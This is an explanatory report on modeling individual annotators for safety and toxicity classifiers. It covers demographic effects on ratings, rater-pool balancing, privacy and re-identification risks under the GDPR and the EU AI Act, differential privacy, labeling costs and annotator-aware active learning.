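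How much demographics help also depends on how much raters disagree. Cai and Zafarani split MHS at random 1,400 times, always testing on raters who were not in the training set. Demographics tended to help more when raters agreed about the training comments (the gain had a correlation of −0.32 with training disagreement) and disagreed about the test comments (0.26 with test disagreement). Consistent training labels may make group patterns easier to learn, while disagreement about the test comments leaves more for those patterns to explain.

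In a favorable split with a suitable model, demographics raised AUC from 64.7 to 66.0. When the researchers shuffled the demographic answers among raters, AUC was 64.5. Demographics can therefore carry some information, but even in good conditions they added only about a point.

Much of the remaining conflict between findings comes from the choice of baseline. Demographics look useful when the baseline model has only the text, but redundant when it also has a working rater ID. Some systems use both demographics and rater identity without separating their effects. For example, the model in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2026) combines demographic embeddings with an embedding for each rater, so its strong results on divisive datasets don't by themselves show that the demographics are responsible.

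Whether demographics help also depends on training. When Cai and Zafarani described the rater in a prompt to three language models they had not trained on the task, AUC on POPQUORN fell by 2 to 8 points.

### Predicting groups instead of individuals

*The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the disagreement about an item each demographic attribute explains. No single attribute explained more than 1.7% in DICES, 2.6% in POPQUORN or 6.2% in D3CODE. Agreement rates between raters within the same group differed by at most 3.1 percentage points from those between raters in different groups.

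These percentages limit what any model can gain. Suppose a model already predicts the average rating of every item correctly. If it then made perfect use of an attribute that explains 1.7% of the remaining variation, its squared error would fall by 1.7% and its typical error by less than 1%. If the attribute explained 6.2%, the typical error would fall by about 3%.

Averages are easier to predict than individual ratings. If individual quirks have variance σ², they contribute only σ²/n to the variance of the average of n people, while a difference between groups does not shrink as n grows. In models that Wang and colleagues trained, demographics did not improve predictions for individuals, but they reduced the squared error on the share of all raters who found a text offensive from 0.120 to 0.095. The error fell further, to 0.075, when the model reasoned explicitly about how the profile might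 matter. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) likewise reports that removing demographic groups usually worsened predictions of a population's opinions.

Some of that improvement may come from more varied answers more than from knowledge of the groups. Wang and colleagues' models answer yes or no for each rater. A model that receives only the text tends to give every rater the same answer, so its average tends toward 0% or 100%. Adding profiles varies the answers, which can bring the average closer to a real split of, say, 30% even if the model picks the wrong people as dissenters. A control with random profiles would help test this.

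A rater's attribute may also affect judgments of only some texts. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, tested for this with regressions that gave each rater a personal baseline, so that one strict person's labels would not count as independent evidence about a group. In both MHS and POPQUORN, no rater attribute had a clear effect by itself. Most of the clear effects came from features of the text, such as the number of hateful words.

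But in POPQUORN, hateful words influenced older raters' scores more than younger raters', and the effect of mentioning people by name differed by gender. A model that adds the same adjustment to all of a group's ratings would miss both patterns, while one that combines rater and text features, as DiADEM does, could in principle learn them. Maurer and colleagues used a method that pushes small, uncertain effects toward zero, so age or race may still have weak general effects. The patterns also varied considerably between datasets, so a developer can't assume they will appear in new data.

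These findings suggest choosing a jury's modeled raters by their demographic answers and predicting each rater's vote from that rater's own labels.

### Checking group differences with DICES

Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) designed the *DICES Dataset* for comparing groups of raters. They recruited 123 US raters, aiming for ten in each combination of three age groups and four racial or ethnic groups. Each rater answered 16 safety questions about each of 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. Because all raters judged the same conversations, differences between groups can't come from one group having seen worse ones. At the median of two minutes per conversation, each rater would need nearly 12 hours to judge the full set.

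Aroyo and colleagues then removed 19 people for poor work, such as answering suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. The remaining 104 raters supplied 36,400 overall verdicts. The published counts imply that this filter removed 14 of the 61 men but only 5 of the 62 women, and 6 of the 29 Black raters but none of the 22 Latine raters. Quality control can therefore upset the balance that a developer has paid for. (The training splits that Orlikowski and colleagues list for this dataset contain all 123 raters, so their safety results probably include the people whom Aroyo and colleagues removed.)

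Which group's raters agreed most with one another depends on the measure. Latine raters had the highest inter-rater reliability, which corrects for chance agreement. White raters were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer, and multiracial raters were the least likely. Both measures describe agreement within a group, so two groups with the same score can still give opposite answers.

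There is a clearer gap between the crowd and Google's own safety experts, with disagreement on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the expert's label was "unsafe" and the crowd's majority label was "safe", and in 4% it was the other way round. The crowd chose "safe" more often than the experts even though one "yes" to any of the 16 questions made a rater's verdict "unsafe". Perfect demographic balance in the rater pool would not necessarily close this gap.

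DICES is also too small for fine comparisons. Excluding the 13 multiracial raters, who were not part of the original 12-group plan, each group has between seven and eight people on average. Dividing the groups by gender reduces that average to fewer than four.

### How many people a balanced pool takes

A developer who wants 30 raters in every group is setting a modest target. If 20% of a group would call a response unsafe, the standard error of that share with 30 raters is about 7 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two such groups is about 10 points, so on a single item only a gap of roughly 20 points would be clearly distinguishable from chance.

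Five racial groups, three genders, three political leanings and four age bands make 5 × 3 × 3 × 4 = 180 combinations. At 30 raters per combination, the developer needs 5,400 people.

To find them, the developer has to screen many more people than that total. If a group makes up 1% of applicants, finding 30 members takes about 3,000 screenings on average, and nearly 4,000 for a 95% chance of finding that many. Cells can be much rarer than groups. Suppose 1% of applicants are non-binary, 5% belong to a particular racial group, a third have a given political leaning and a quarter fall in a given age band. If these traits were independent, one applicant in 24,000 would have all four, and the developer would have to screen about 720,000 people on average to find 30.

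The developer can avoid most of this by balancing each attribute separately. A pool of 150 people could include 30 from each racial group, 50 of each gender, 50 of each political leaning and 37 or 38 in each age band. The developer would still have to screen thousands of people to find 50 non-binary raters, and could learn almost nothing from the pool about, for example, young conservative Asian women.

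Another option is to recruit unevenly and correct the results with weights. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) reports a sample of 23,404, stratified across 22 demographic groups and weighted to match the census. Weighting corrects the proportions but can't supply the views of people missing from the sample. Even a sample that large contains less evidence about safety than its size suggests, because 65% of comparisons between models on trust, ethics and safety ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. A developer would therefore need about 2.6 times as many comparisons to get the same number of clear preferences.

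*Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) reviews 103 datasets on the quality of arguments. Only five had raters chosen to balance some characteristic, and 45 include no information about the raters.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest that a developer who can't recruit a fully representative pool should balance the attributes that affect ratings most, such as race in their data. For a classifier that screens insults, it would also make sense to recruit extra raters from the groups that the insults target. Balancing two attributes, one with five categories and one with three, takes 15 cells instead of 180 and 450 raters instead of 5,400. Collecting fewer attributes also leaves the developer with less sensitive data to protect and fewer legal limits.

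## What does holding personal data about raters require?

Modeling individual annotators requires a long record of each person's judgments. That record is personal data even if the developer never asks raters about themselves, and it can reveal more about them than a survey would.

| What the developer holds | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Persistent rater ID | which labels came from the same person and, to anyone with the payment records, that person's name |
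| Label history | political, religious or sexual views; how often the person makes mistakes |
| Survey answers | race, religion or health and, in combination, who the person is |
| Rater embedding | a summary of the label history, sometimes with clues to demographics |
| Predicted labels | how the person would probably judge content they never saw |

Raters' labels can reveal their politics even if nobody asks about them. A rater who marks insults against one party's voters as hateful, but not the same insults against the other party's voters, reveals a political leaning. Someone who labels ordinary questions about gay relationships as unsafe reveals a view about sexuality, and perhaps about religion. One such label means little, but a model needs dozens or hundreds of labels to learn a person's habits, and that is enough for someone reading the labels to notice those habits too.

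Rater embeddings can also carry demographic information. Deng and colleagues observed that different demographic features were common in different clusters of their embeddings, even though the model never received any demographics. This suggests that someone who obtained the embeddings could partly guess the raters' demographics, although the researchers argue that their method protects privacy because it doesn't need demographic data.

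The privacy risk depends on the task. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) argues that releasing individual labels under randomized IDs usually carries little risk, because the raters are mostly professionals who gave informed consent and identifying them takes substantial prior knowledge. That is plausible for doctors reading medical scans, whose labels mainly show how they diagnose, but less so for crowd workers judging political insults, whose labels could reveal their own political views.

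### How to identify a rater without a name

Removing names doesn't hide people with rare combinations of traits. Suppose a pool has 100 raters, of whom 49% are women, 49% are men and 2% are non-binary, spread evenly over four age bands. Gender and age then make 12 cells within each racial group. If the traits are independent, the number of people who can expect to be alone in their cell is:

| Racial group | Raters | Expected number alone in their cell | Share of the group |
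|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 0.9 | 2% |
| B | 15 | 2.6 | 18% |
| C | 12 | 3.0 | 25% |
| D | 8 | 3.3 | 41% |
| E | 5 | 3.0 | 60% |

The pool is invented, but any pool of this size with a few small groups would look similar. About 13 of the 100 raters are alone in their cell, and about 12 of them come from the four smaller groups. The people most exposed are often the ones whose judgments the developer wanted to preserve.

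A manager who knows that only one woman over 60 from group D works on the project can find her row and read every label she gave. A stranger would also have to know or guess that she worked on the project.

Label histories can single out individual raters even without demographic data. Suppose 100 raters label the same 20 yes/no items, and on each item 80% choose one answer and 20% the other. Two raters give the same answer to an item with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, and the same answers to all 20 with probability 0.68²⁰, or about 0.00045. The pool contains 4,950 pairs of raters, so only about two pairs would have identical histories, and after 40 items there would almost certainly be none. Anyone who knows some of a rater's labels, perhaps because the rater complained to colleagues about particular items, could use them to find that rater's other labels.

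Researchers who want others to study disagreement have to weigh the value of sharing rater data against the raters' privacy. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (2021) urges developers to publish each rater's labels, preferably anonymously, and to include demographics when they can do so responsibly. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a guide to documenting crowdsourced datasets, warns that publishing demographics can unintentionally make raters identifiable.

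*A View From Somewhere* (2023), a dataset of judgments about how similar faces look, replaces each rater's Mechanical Turk ID with a random one. It also includes each rater's age, nationality, ancestry and gender identity, published with their consent. The random ID makes it harder to look up a worker on the platform, but the four attributes together may still identify someone.

### When rater data counts as anonymous

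The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, does not apply to anonymous data. The EDPB, the board of EU data protection authorities, issued its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) for consultation in July. Under this draft, a person is identifiable, even without a name, if someone can distinguish them from others, and so treat them differently, by means reasonably likely to be used.

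One of the EDPB's examples closely resembles annotator-level modeling. Several websites send an advertising company their visitors' browsing records under pseudonyms. The company never learns the visitors' names, but it links the records, builds profiles and chooses which advertisements each visitor sees, so the visitors are identifiable to it. A developer seems to be in the same position if it links a rater's labels under a persistent ID, models the rater and then chooses which items to send them.

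The draft sets out three tests for anonymity:

- **No record isolation:** the data contains no unique combination of values that relates to one person.
- **No linkage:** nobody can match a record to other data about the same person. Answers to an opinion survey may pass if they include no demographics that someone could trace.
- **No inference:** nobody can use the data to reach a specific and meaningful conclusion about one person. This test also covers group totals and trained AI models.

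Data that passes all three tests is anonymous, and data that fails any of them needs further analysis. If some people remain identifiable and the developer doesn't handle their records separately, the whole dataset counts as personal data. The 13 exposed raters in the example could therefore bring the records of all 100 under the GDPR.

The EDPB suggests applying the inference test to an opaque model by comparing what the model reveals about a person with what it would reveal if the developer had left out that person's records. Leaving out one rater would barely change a prediction of how women in general judge a comment. But a rater's embedding would not exist without that rater's labels, so it is very likely personal data for anyone who can tell whose it is.

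The same labels can be personal data for one company and anonymous for another. If a labeling company keeps the names and passes on coded labels, the labels may be anonymous for a recipient that has no realistic way to identify the raters. A contract that forbids re-identification helps but isn't enough by itself. A developer also can't avoid the law just by having a contractor handle the data on its behalf, because the test is then whether the developer could identify the raters.

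### What the law requires in late 2026

The GDPR requires a legal basis for holding any personal data, such as a contract, consent or a legitimate interest that outweighs the risk to the person. The collector must tell raters what it holds, why, and who will receive it. It must tell them about a recipient even if that recipient cannot identify anyone, according to a court ruling that the EDPB cites. The collector must also secure the data, give raters a copy on request and delete what it no longer needs.

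The GDPR sets stricter rules for special categories of personal data. *Article 4a*, an annotated legal text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists them: race and ethnicity, political views, religious and philosophical convictions, trade union membership, genetics, biometrics used to identify someone, health, and sex life or sexual orientation. Age and gender are not on the list. The GDPR forbids using data in these categories unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or research with suitable safeguards.

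Labels can also fall under the EU's rules on special categories of personal data. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these categories include data that indirectly reveals a sensitive trait. The case concerned officials whose published declarations named their partners and so could disclose their sexual orientation. A rater's label history could qualify in the same way if it reveals their politics.

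Consent is a weak legal basis for holding raters' personal data when they depend on the collector for work. The GDPR accepts consent only if people give it freely, and EU regulators doubt that employees can usually refuse an employer. To rely on consent, a developer would have to offer the same pay and amount of work to raters who decline, and make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. Offering the same amount of work is hard if the developer also uses the data to select a balanced pool of raters.

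The EU AI Act offers another route. It originally let only providers of high-risk AI systems use special categories of data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* replaced that provision with a new Article 4a, which also covers providers and deployers of other AI systems and models, presumably including most reward models and safety classifiers. The amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to *Rewriting the rules of AI*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

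For these other systems, using the data must be strictly necessary to detect or correct biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The developer must also meet all of these conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not do the job.
- The developer technically limits re-use of the data and protects it with state-of-the-art measures, including pseudonyms.
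- Only authorized people have access, and the developer documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- The developer records why it needed this data and why other data would not have worked.

Article 4a adds to the GDPR without replacing it, and it doesn't oblige developers of these other systems to look for bias. Its conditions suit a permanent jury much less well than a temporary audit of whose judgments a classifier gets wrong, because a jury with seats assigned by race needs the raters' answers about race for as long as it runs. Developers would also struggle to show that demographic data is strictly necessary for predicting individual raters, since rater IDs make it largely redundant. They could not rely on Article 4a to publish raters' race,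 because other parties would then have access to it.

The GDPR may change soon. In October 2026 the Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that member states had agreed a position on simplifying it, which they must still negotiate with the European Parliament. The member states want to keep the current definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonyms, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*.

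The European Commission has also proposed an exemption for special categories of data in AI development. According to a Council of the EU document, it would apply only where the developer does not aim to process such data but some remains anyway. That might eventually cover political views that show up in toxicity labels, but not a survey that asks raters for their race.

In the United States, the rules vary by state. California's Consumer Privacy Act has fully covered employees, job applicants and independent contractors since 2023. A business above the law's size thresholds must tell raters what personal data it collects and let them see, correct and delete that data. Raters can also limit some uses of sensitive information such as race, religion and sexual orientation. Virginia and Colorado require consent for sensitive data, but their general privacy laws exclude people acting in an employment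 context, so they may not protect paid raters.

### Safeguards and their price

The easiest safeguard is to ask raters fewer questions. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (2023) found that demographics did little to help model individual raters, and it suggests that "privacy by design" may be possible because knowing more about raters is sometimes irrelevant. Fleisig and colleagues propose replacing some demographic questions with less invasive ones about people's online preferences. This reduces what a leak would disclose, but it may not make raters harder to identify, because a combination of harmless answers can be unique to one person.

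In a small pool, coarser categories leave far fewer people alone in their cell. In the invented pool of 100, merging the four age bands into two cuts the expected number from about 13 to 5, and dropping age altogether cuts it to between one and two. But without age data, the developer can no longer balance the pool by age or check whether a model fails older raters. Neither change disguises the label histories.

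Making answers optional gives raters more control but shrinks the groups. If a fifth of a group declines, the standard error of its average rises by about 12%. The loss could be worse if the people who decline also judge content differently, which the developer would struggle to check.

Separate storage means keeping survey answers, payment records and labels in different systems and letting few people link them. An intruder who copies the labels then gets no names or demographics. But the data remains personal for a developer who can link the systems, and the developer must do so each time it trains a model that uses demographics.

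A larger pool of raters makes rare combinations less rare, and Davani and colleagues had suggested larger pools as a way to reduce privacy risks. Their work used 18 and 82 raters, while *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* showed that one model can learn 5,002 individual raters. The paper adds that better privacy also requires combining the individual predictions effectively before anyone uses them, which it did not study. Each rater's embedding remains just as personal in a larger pool.

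### What deletion means for a trained model

A rater who withdraws consent can generally demand deletion of their data under the GDPR unless the collector has another legal basis for keeping it. Deleting the survey answers and labels is simple if the developer knows where all the copies are, and so is deleting the rater's embedding. In jury learning the embedding is 32 numbers, and without them the model can no longer produce predictions for that individual.

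Removing the person's data from the shared network is harder, because the network also learned from their labels. Only retraining without those labels is certain to remove their influence. Whether the law requires retraining probably depends on whether anyone could still infer something specific about the person from the network. Twenty labels among the 538,100 used for jury learning are unlikely to allow that, but the 18 raters in the Gab Hate Corpus each contributed, on average, a much larger share of the data. The person's labels may also have influenced any language model that the developer trained against the reward model.

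Retraining after every deletion request would be expensive, so a developer might collect requests and retrain once a month. It could also divide the raters into ten groups and train a separate model on each, so that one deletion affects only one model. But each model would then learn from a tenth of the raters, which weakens the pooling that lets annotator-level modeling work with few labels per person.

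Lowmanstone and colleagues found that raters who share less are not noticeably harder to predict, so deleting only part of a rater's history may offer little protection.

### Differential privacy for each rater

Publishing only group averages doesn't always protect individuals. Suppose 54 raters have an average toxicity score of 0.500 on a scale from 0 to 1. One person leaves, and the developer publishes a new average of 0.4906 for the other 53. The total has fallen from 27 (54 × 0.500) to 26 (53 × 0.4906), so the person who left had a score of 1. The EDPB gives a similar example in which subtracting one salary total from another reveals an engineer's pay.

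Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to whatever the developer releases. At the level of the rater, it requires that for any two datasets that differ only in one rater's data, and any set of possible outputs S,

P(output in S, first dataset) ≤ e^ε × P(output in S, second dataset).

In differential privacy, a smaller ε gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, replacing everything one person contributed can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most e, or about 2.72. The guarantee has to cover the person's whole history, because a guarantee of ε = 1 for each single label weakens to ε = 200 for someone who gave 200 labels.

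If m raters give scores between 0 and 1, replacing one rater changes the average by at most 1/m. The developer can meet the guarantee by adding noise from a Laplace distribution centered at zero with scale 1/(m × ε), which is 1/m at ε = 1. The table compares this noise with ordinary sampling error, assuming that raters' scores have a standard deviation of 0.2.

| Raters in the group | Noise scale | Noise stays within this range 95% of the time | Standard error from sampling |
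|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.2 | ±0.60 | 0.089 |
| 54 | 0.019 | ±0.055 | 0.027 |
| 17,280 | 0.00006 | ±0.0002 | 0.0015 |

The noise added for privacy affects small groups most, because it grows in proportion to 1/m as the group size m shrinks, while sampling error grows only in proportion to 1/√m. For the full pool of 17,280 raters, the noise adds almost no error. For 54 raters, it is about as large as the sampling error, which is tolerable for a single average. For five raters, it is too large for the result to be useful.

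When the developer releases many numbers about the same people, each number needs more noise to keep the same overall level of privacy protection. To publish the group's average on each of 100 comments at a total ε of 1, the developer could give each average an ε of 0.01. The noise scale for 54 raters would then be 1.85, which is wider than the entire rating scale. More sophisticated privacy accounting reduces the noise, but the developer still can't publish detailed item-by-item results for small groups at this level of protection.

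Developers can also train a model with differential privacy, by capping each rater's influence on every update and adding noise. This protects the shared network but not an embedding that other people can see, because a useful embedding has to change when the rater's labels change. Because the guarantee limits how much any one person can affect the result, the model is also less likely to learn a view held by one rater than a view shared by 40.

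### Learning from anonymized feedback

A more radical approach is to train without knowing which rater gave which label. Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, do this for simulated robots and vehicles. Their method, P3L, learns from a crowd's comparisons of recorded behaviors and then adapts to a new person:

1. An encoder turns each recording into a vector. It learns without any labels, by placing two partly hidden copies of one recording close together and a different recording farther away.
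2. For each comparison, the method subtracts the rejected recording's vector from the preferred one's.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the few directions along which these differences vary most. The method keeps each direction and its opposite, because one person may want what another dislikes.
4. A new person makes some comparisons, and the directions that best predict those choices get the most weight. The weighted sum becomes a reward for training the robot.

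Kalra and colleagues compared this with a single reward model for everybody and with a version whose encoder uses rater IDs to place behaviors close together if the same person preferred them. The table shows how often each correctly predicted new choices.

| Task | Users | Comparisons from each new user | One reward model | P3L without IDs | P3L with IDs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway driving | 3 | 30 | 70.2% | 78.7% | 84.9% |
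| Robot arm | 4 | 60 | 54.7% | 93.5% | 93.0% |
| Humanoid robot | 5 | 250 | 76.3% | 77.9% | 88.3% |
| Kitchen, two goals | 2 | 15 | 50.0% | 90.4% | 100.0% |
| Kitchen, three goals | 3 | 90 | 53.2% | 82.7% | 84.1% |
| Kitchen, four goals | 4 | 180 | 55.3% | 72.2% | 78.4% |

Although those predictions look good, the robots often behaved much worse without IDs. In the kitchen with four goals, robots trained without IDs did what the user wanted 4.6% of the time, compared with 66.1% with IDs. With two goals, the figures were 33.4% and 83.4%. Training favors whatever behavior scores highest, so it can exploit reward errors that barely affect accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The gap was much smaller on the robot arm, where the average reward was 28.6 without IDs and 31.7 with them.

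The method also handled some preferences missing from its training data. When the researchers left users with a particular goal out of training and then adapted the method to such a user with 30 comparisons, the version without IDs predicted 78.0% of choices on the highway and 94.3% on the robot arm.

These preferences are easy to learn because each user cared about one goal, such as opening the microwave or moving the kettle, and no task had more than five users. The researchers also had to choose the number of directions in advance. Raters who judge safety weigh many considerations at once, and nobody knows beforehand how many matter.

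The crowd's opinions seem to matter little in the version without IDs. Reversing a rater's choice flips the sign of the difference vector. PCA depends on products of the vector's entries, where the minus signs cancel, and on the average vector, which is close to zero when opinion is evenly split. The encoder doesn't use the choices. The directions therefore mostly describe how the behaviors differ, and nearly all the information about preferences comes from the new person.

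That is good for the crowd's privacy, but it limits what the method can do for oversight. To predict a particular juror's choices, a developer would still need 15 to 250 comparisons that it knows came from that juror. Without knowing which of the crowd's labels came from the same rater, the developer also could not tell a consistent dissenter from a careless rater.

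## How much does it cost, and what lowers the cost?

Labels are usually the largest expense in annotator-level modeling. The price of one depends on how long it takes, what the rater earns and what the platform adds:

price per label = hourly pay × (1 + platform fee) × seconds per label / 3,600.

According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers should pay raters at least $12 an hour and may not pay less than $8. Prolific adds a fee of 42.857% for companies and 33.3% for universities and non-profits. A company that pays raters $12 an hour therefore spends $17.14 an hour in total, so $0.50 buys 105 seconds of a rater's time.

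### What a label costs

Short, simple judgments cost much less than $0.50 each. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Prolific raters labeled 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech for a total of $416, or $0.083 per comment. The wage bill implies about 19 seconds per comment. For *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), crowd workers marked opinions about particular features of a product or service. Three labels per example cost £0.41, or about £0.14 per label.

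Judging chatbot responses takes longer. The 21 raters in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed 56 to 57 seconds per judgment, which would cost about $0.27 at Prolific's recommended pay. That time excludes pauses of more than 30 seconds, which a developer paying by the hour would also pay for. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), raters read a deliberately difficult question and two long answers, and took 419 seconds on average to choose between them. At the same pay, each comparison would cost $2.00.

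Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) report in *Skywork-Reward-V2* that the data behind a series of open reward models cost $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison. Fewer than 20 trained raters spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each comparison and produced 2,000 to 3,000 a week over about nine months.

Those prices may be too low for annotator-level modeling. Some of the paper's authors helped with the labeling without pay. The raters also started with objective, uncontroversial comparisons, followed written criteria for each one, and discarded those they couldn't decide. A developer who wants to know how people disagree has to pay for the comparisons this project discarded, which probably take longer to judge.

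Platform fees can also raise the cost per label for large panels. Amazon Mechanical Turk, which closed on September 30, 2026, charged a fee of 20% of a rater's pay, plus another 20% on tasks with ten or more raters, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Pricing*. At $0.50 per label before fees, nine raters cost $5.40 and ten cost $7.00. Prolific lists no such surcharge.

Experts cost several times as much as crowd raters. Prolific's *Domain Experts* recommends starting at $30 an hour for language specialists, $50 for scientists and programmers, and $100 for healthcare professionals. These rates are close to the wider market. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, a job board that had collected 3,262 advertised rates from 49 platforms, reported a median of $50 an hour for AI-training work on December 5, 2026.

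Advertised pay for similar expertise varies widely. For law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists a median of $24 an hour on one platform and $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters have offered civil rights attorneys $400 an hour.

### A worked budget

Suppose a developer has 20,000 items and pays $0.50 per label. At three labels per item, it needs 60,000 labels, which cost $30,000. At ten labels per item, enough to show roughly how opinion divides, it needs 200,000 labels, which cost $100,000. If 1,000 raters share that work, each gives 200 labels and works for just under six hours. On most datasets, average gains leveled off at about 200 labels per rater.

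The $100,000 pays only for the labels. The table adds some other costs at Prolific's recommended pay, under assumptions that another project might change.

| Extra cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Screening | 3,000 one-minute questionnaires, to find 30 people from a group that makes up 1% of applicants | $860 |
| Survey | five minutes for each of 1,000 raters | $1,430 |
| Return bonuses | $1 for each of five return sessions, plus the fee | $7,140 |
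| Repeat items | 20 per rater, to measure consistency | $10,000 |
| Raters who leave | 250 extra people who stop after 100 labels | $12,500 |

These come to about $32,000, nearly a third of the cost of the labels. Some of the money spent on people who leave is still useful, because their labels can help train the shared parts of a model. Screening can also be cheaper, since Prolific charges nothing extra to filter participants by answers they have already given. Secure storage, legal advice and deletion requests add to the cost. Much of that work is probably the same for 100 raters as for 1,000, so it takes a bigger share of a small budget.

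If the developer has only $30,000, collecting ten labels per item reduces the number of items from 20,000 to 6,000. The rater pool also has to change, to either 300 raters who give 200 labels each or 1,000 raters who give 60 each. If the extra costs again add about a third, the $30,000 covers about 4,500 items.

The developer could also reserve the large panels for testing. For example, 14,000 training items with three labels each and 1,800 test items with ten labels each also total 60,000 labels. This keeps most of the variety in the training data and still lets the developer measure how well the model predicts a divided panel.

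Hiring experts shrinks the dataset much further. The next table assumes that every rater takes 105 seconds and the platform always adds 42.857%.

| Rater | Hourly pay | Price per label | Cost of 200,000 labels | Items with ten labels for $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd rater | $12 | $0.50 | $100,000 | 6,000 |
| Scientist or programmer | $50 | $2.08 | $417,000 | 1,440 |
| Healthcare professional | $100 | $4.17 | $833,000 | 720 |
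| Civil rights attorney | $400 | $16.67 | $3.3 million | 180 |

At $100 an hour, $30,000 pays for 200 labels from each of 36 experts. If each comparison takes them 419 seconds instead of 105, the same budget covers about 180 items instead of 720.

Time can be as limiting as money. At 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week, the Skywork team would have needed 67 to 100 weeks to produce 200,000 labels. Crowds can work much faster. The crowd studies for *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* each finished within two days. But a developer who wants to measure whether raters change over several months still has to wait those months.

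### Computing costs

Training a rater-aware model is cheap compared with labeling if most of the network is shared across raters. In Davani and colleagues' tests, giving each rater an output layer on a shared encoder added about two minutes to training, while training a separate model for each rater took nearly eight times as long as training one ordinary model.

The larger difference in computation appears when the model runs. A jury of 12 modeled raters needs 12 predictions for each new text. If the rater's information enters after the encoder, the encoder can process the text once, and a small network can use its output to make the 12 predictions. If the rater's information is part of the input, the whole model has to run 12 times.

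The table compares designs for a pool of 1,000 raters and an encoder the size of standard BERT. Such an encoder has about 110 million parameters and represents each word or rater token with 768 numbers.

| Design | Extra numbers to store for 1,000 raters | Full passes for a 12-person jury |
|---|---|---|
| Separate model per rater | 110 billion | 12 |
| Output layer per rater | 1.5 million | 1 |
| Embedding added after the encoder | 32,000 | 1 |
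| Rater token added to the text | 768,000 | 12 |
| Language model that reads each rater's past labels | none, apart from the labels | 12, with long inputs |

The design that takes the least compute to run isn't always the most accurate. *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) lists F1 scores for several designs on human labels. On HS-Brexit, a rater token scored 77.6 and separate output layers scored 71.7. On ConvAbuse, the rater token scored 88.5, a model without rater information 85.9, and separate output layers 82.3. The rater token scored higher than the output layers on both datasets, but it needs a full pass through the model for each juror.

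Long prompts can make a jury expensive. Suppose a language model reads 100 of a juror's past labels, about 10,000 tokens (pieces of words), before each prediction. At $0.25 per million tokens, the top of the range that *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* gives for a self-hosted model, one prediction costs $0.0025 and a 12-person jury costs $0.03 per message. Judging a million messages would cost $30,000, as much as the labeling budget. Saving the model's intermediate results for each juror's examples would cut this cost considerably.

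A developer can also use the jury to label a large set of texts, then train an ordinary classifier on the verdicts. That classifier needs only one pass per message, but changing the jury means relabeling the texts and retraining the classifier.

### Choosing which rater to ask next

Active learning saves labels by letting the current model influence which item people label next. van der Meer (2025), in *Opinion diversity through hybrid intelligence*, extends it to the choice of rater. In each round, this annotator-centric version selects a batch of items, picks one rater for each, adds the new labels to the training set and retrains the model. The rater can be random or chosen by one of these rules:

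- **Label minority:** pick the person who has most often given the label that is rarest so far.
- **Semantic diversity:** pick the person whose earlier items are least like the new one.
- **Representation diversity:** pick the person whose items and labels are least like those of the other available raters.

The best results came from DICES, which has about 73 labels per conversation. In the table, a distance of zero means the predicted split of labels matches the real one perfectly. The last column gives the average distance between the predicted split and a rater's own labels for the tenth of raters for whom it is largest. All the active methods chose the items the model was most uncertain about.

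| Method | Labels saved | F1 against majority labels | Distance from the real split | Distance for the worst-off tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use every label | none | 59.0 | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| Ordinary active learning (all labels for each chosen item) | 0.1% | 46.2 | 0.110 | 0.427 |
| Random rater | 36.8% | 53.2 | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Semantic diversity | 38.2% | 63.1 | 0.098 | 0.447 |
| Representation diversity | 30.0% | 58.9 | 0.142 | 0.370 |

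Choosing raters strategically saved only slightly more labels than choosing them at random, so most of the saving came from collecting labels one at a time instead of all 73 at once. Strategic selection also improved agreement with the majority, which is useful but not the same as representing a minority.

Representation diversity helped the worst-off raters most, but it exaggerated disagreement. Near the end of training, the level of disagreement in the collected labels matched the full data for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% when raters were chosen at random. A rule that favors dissenters will over-represent them, so a developer who uses it would need to correct for this before estimating how common a view is.

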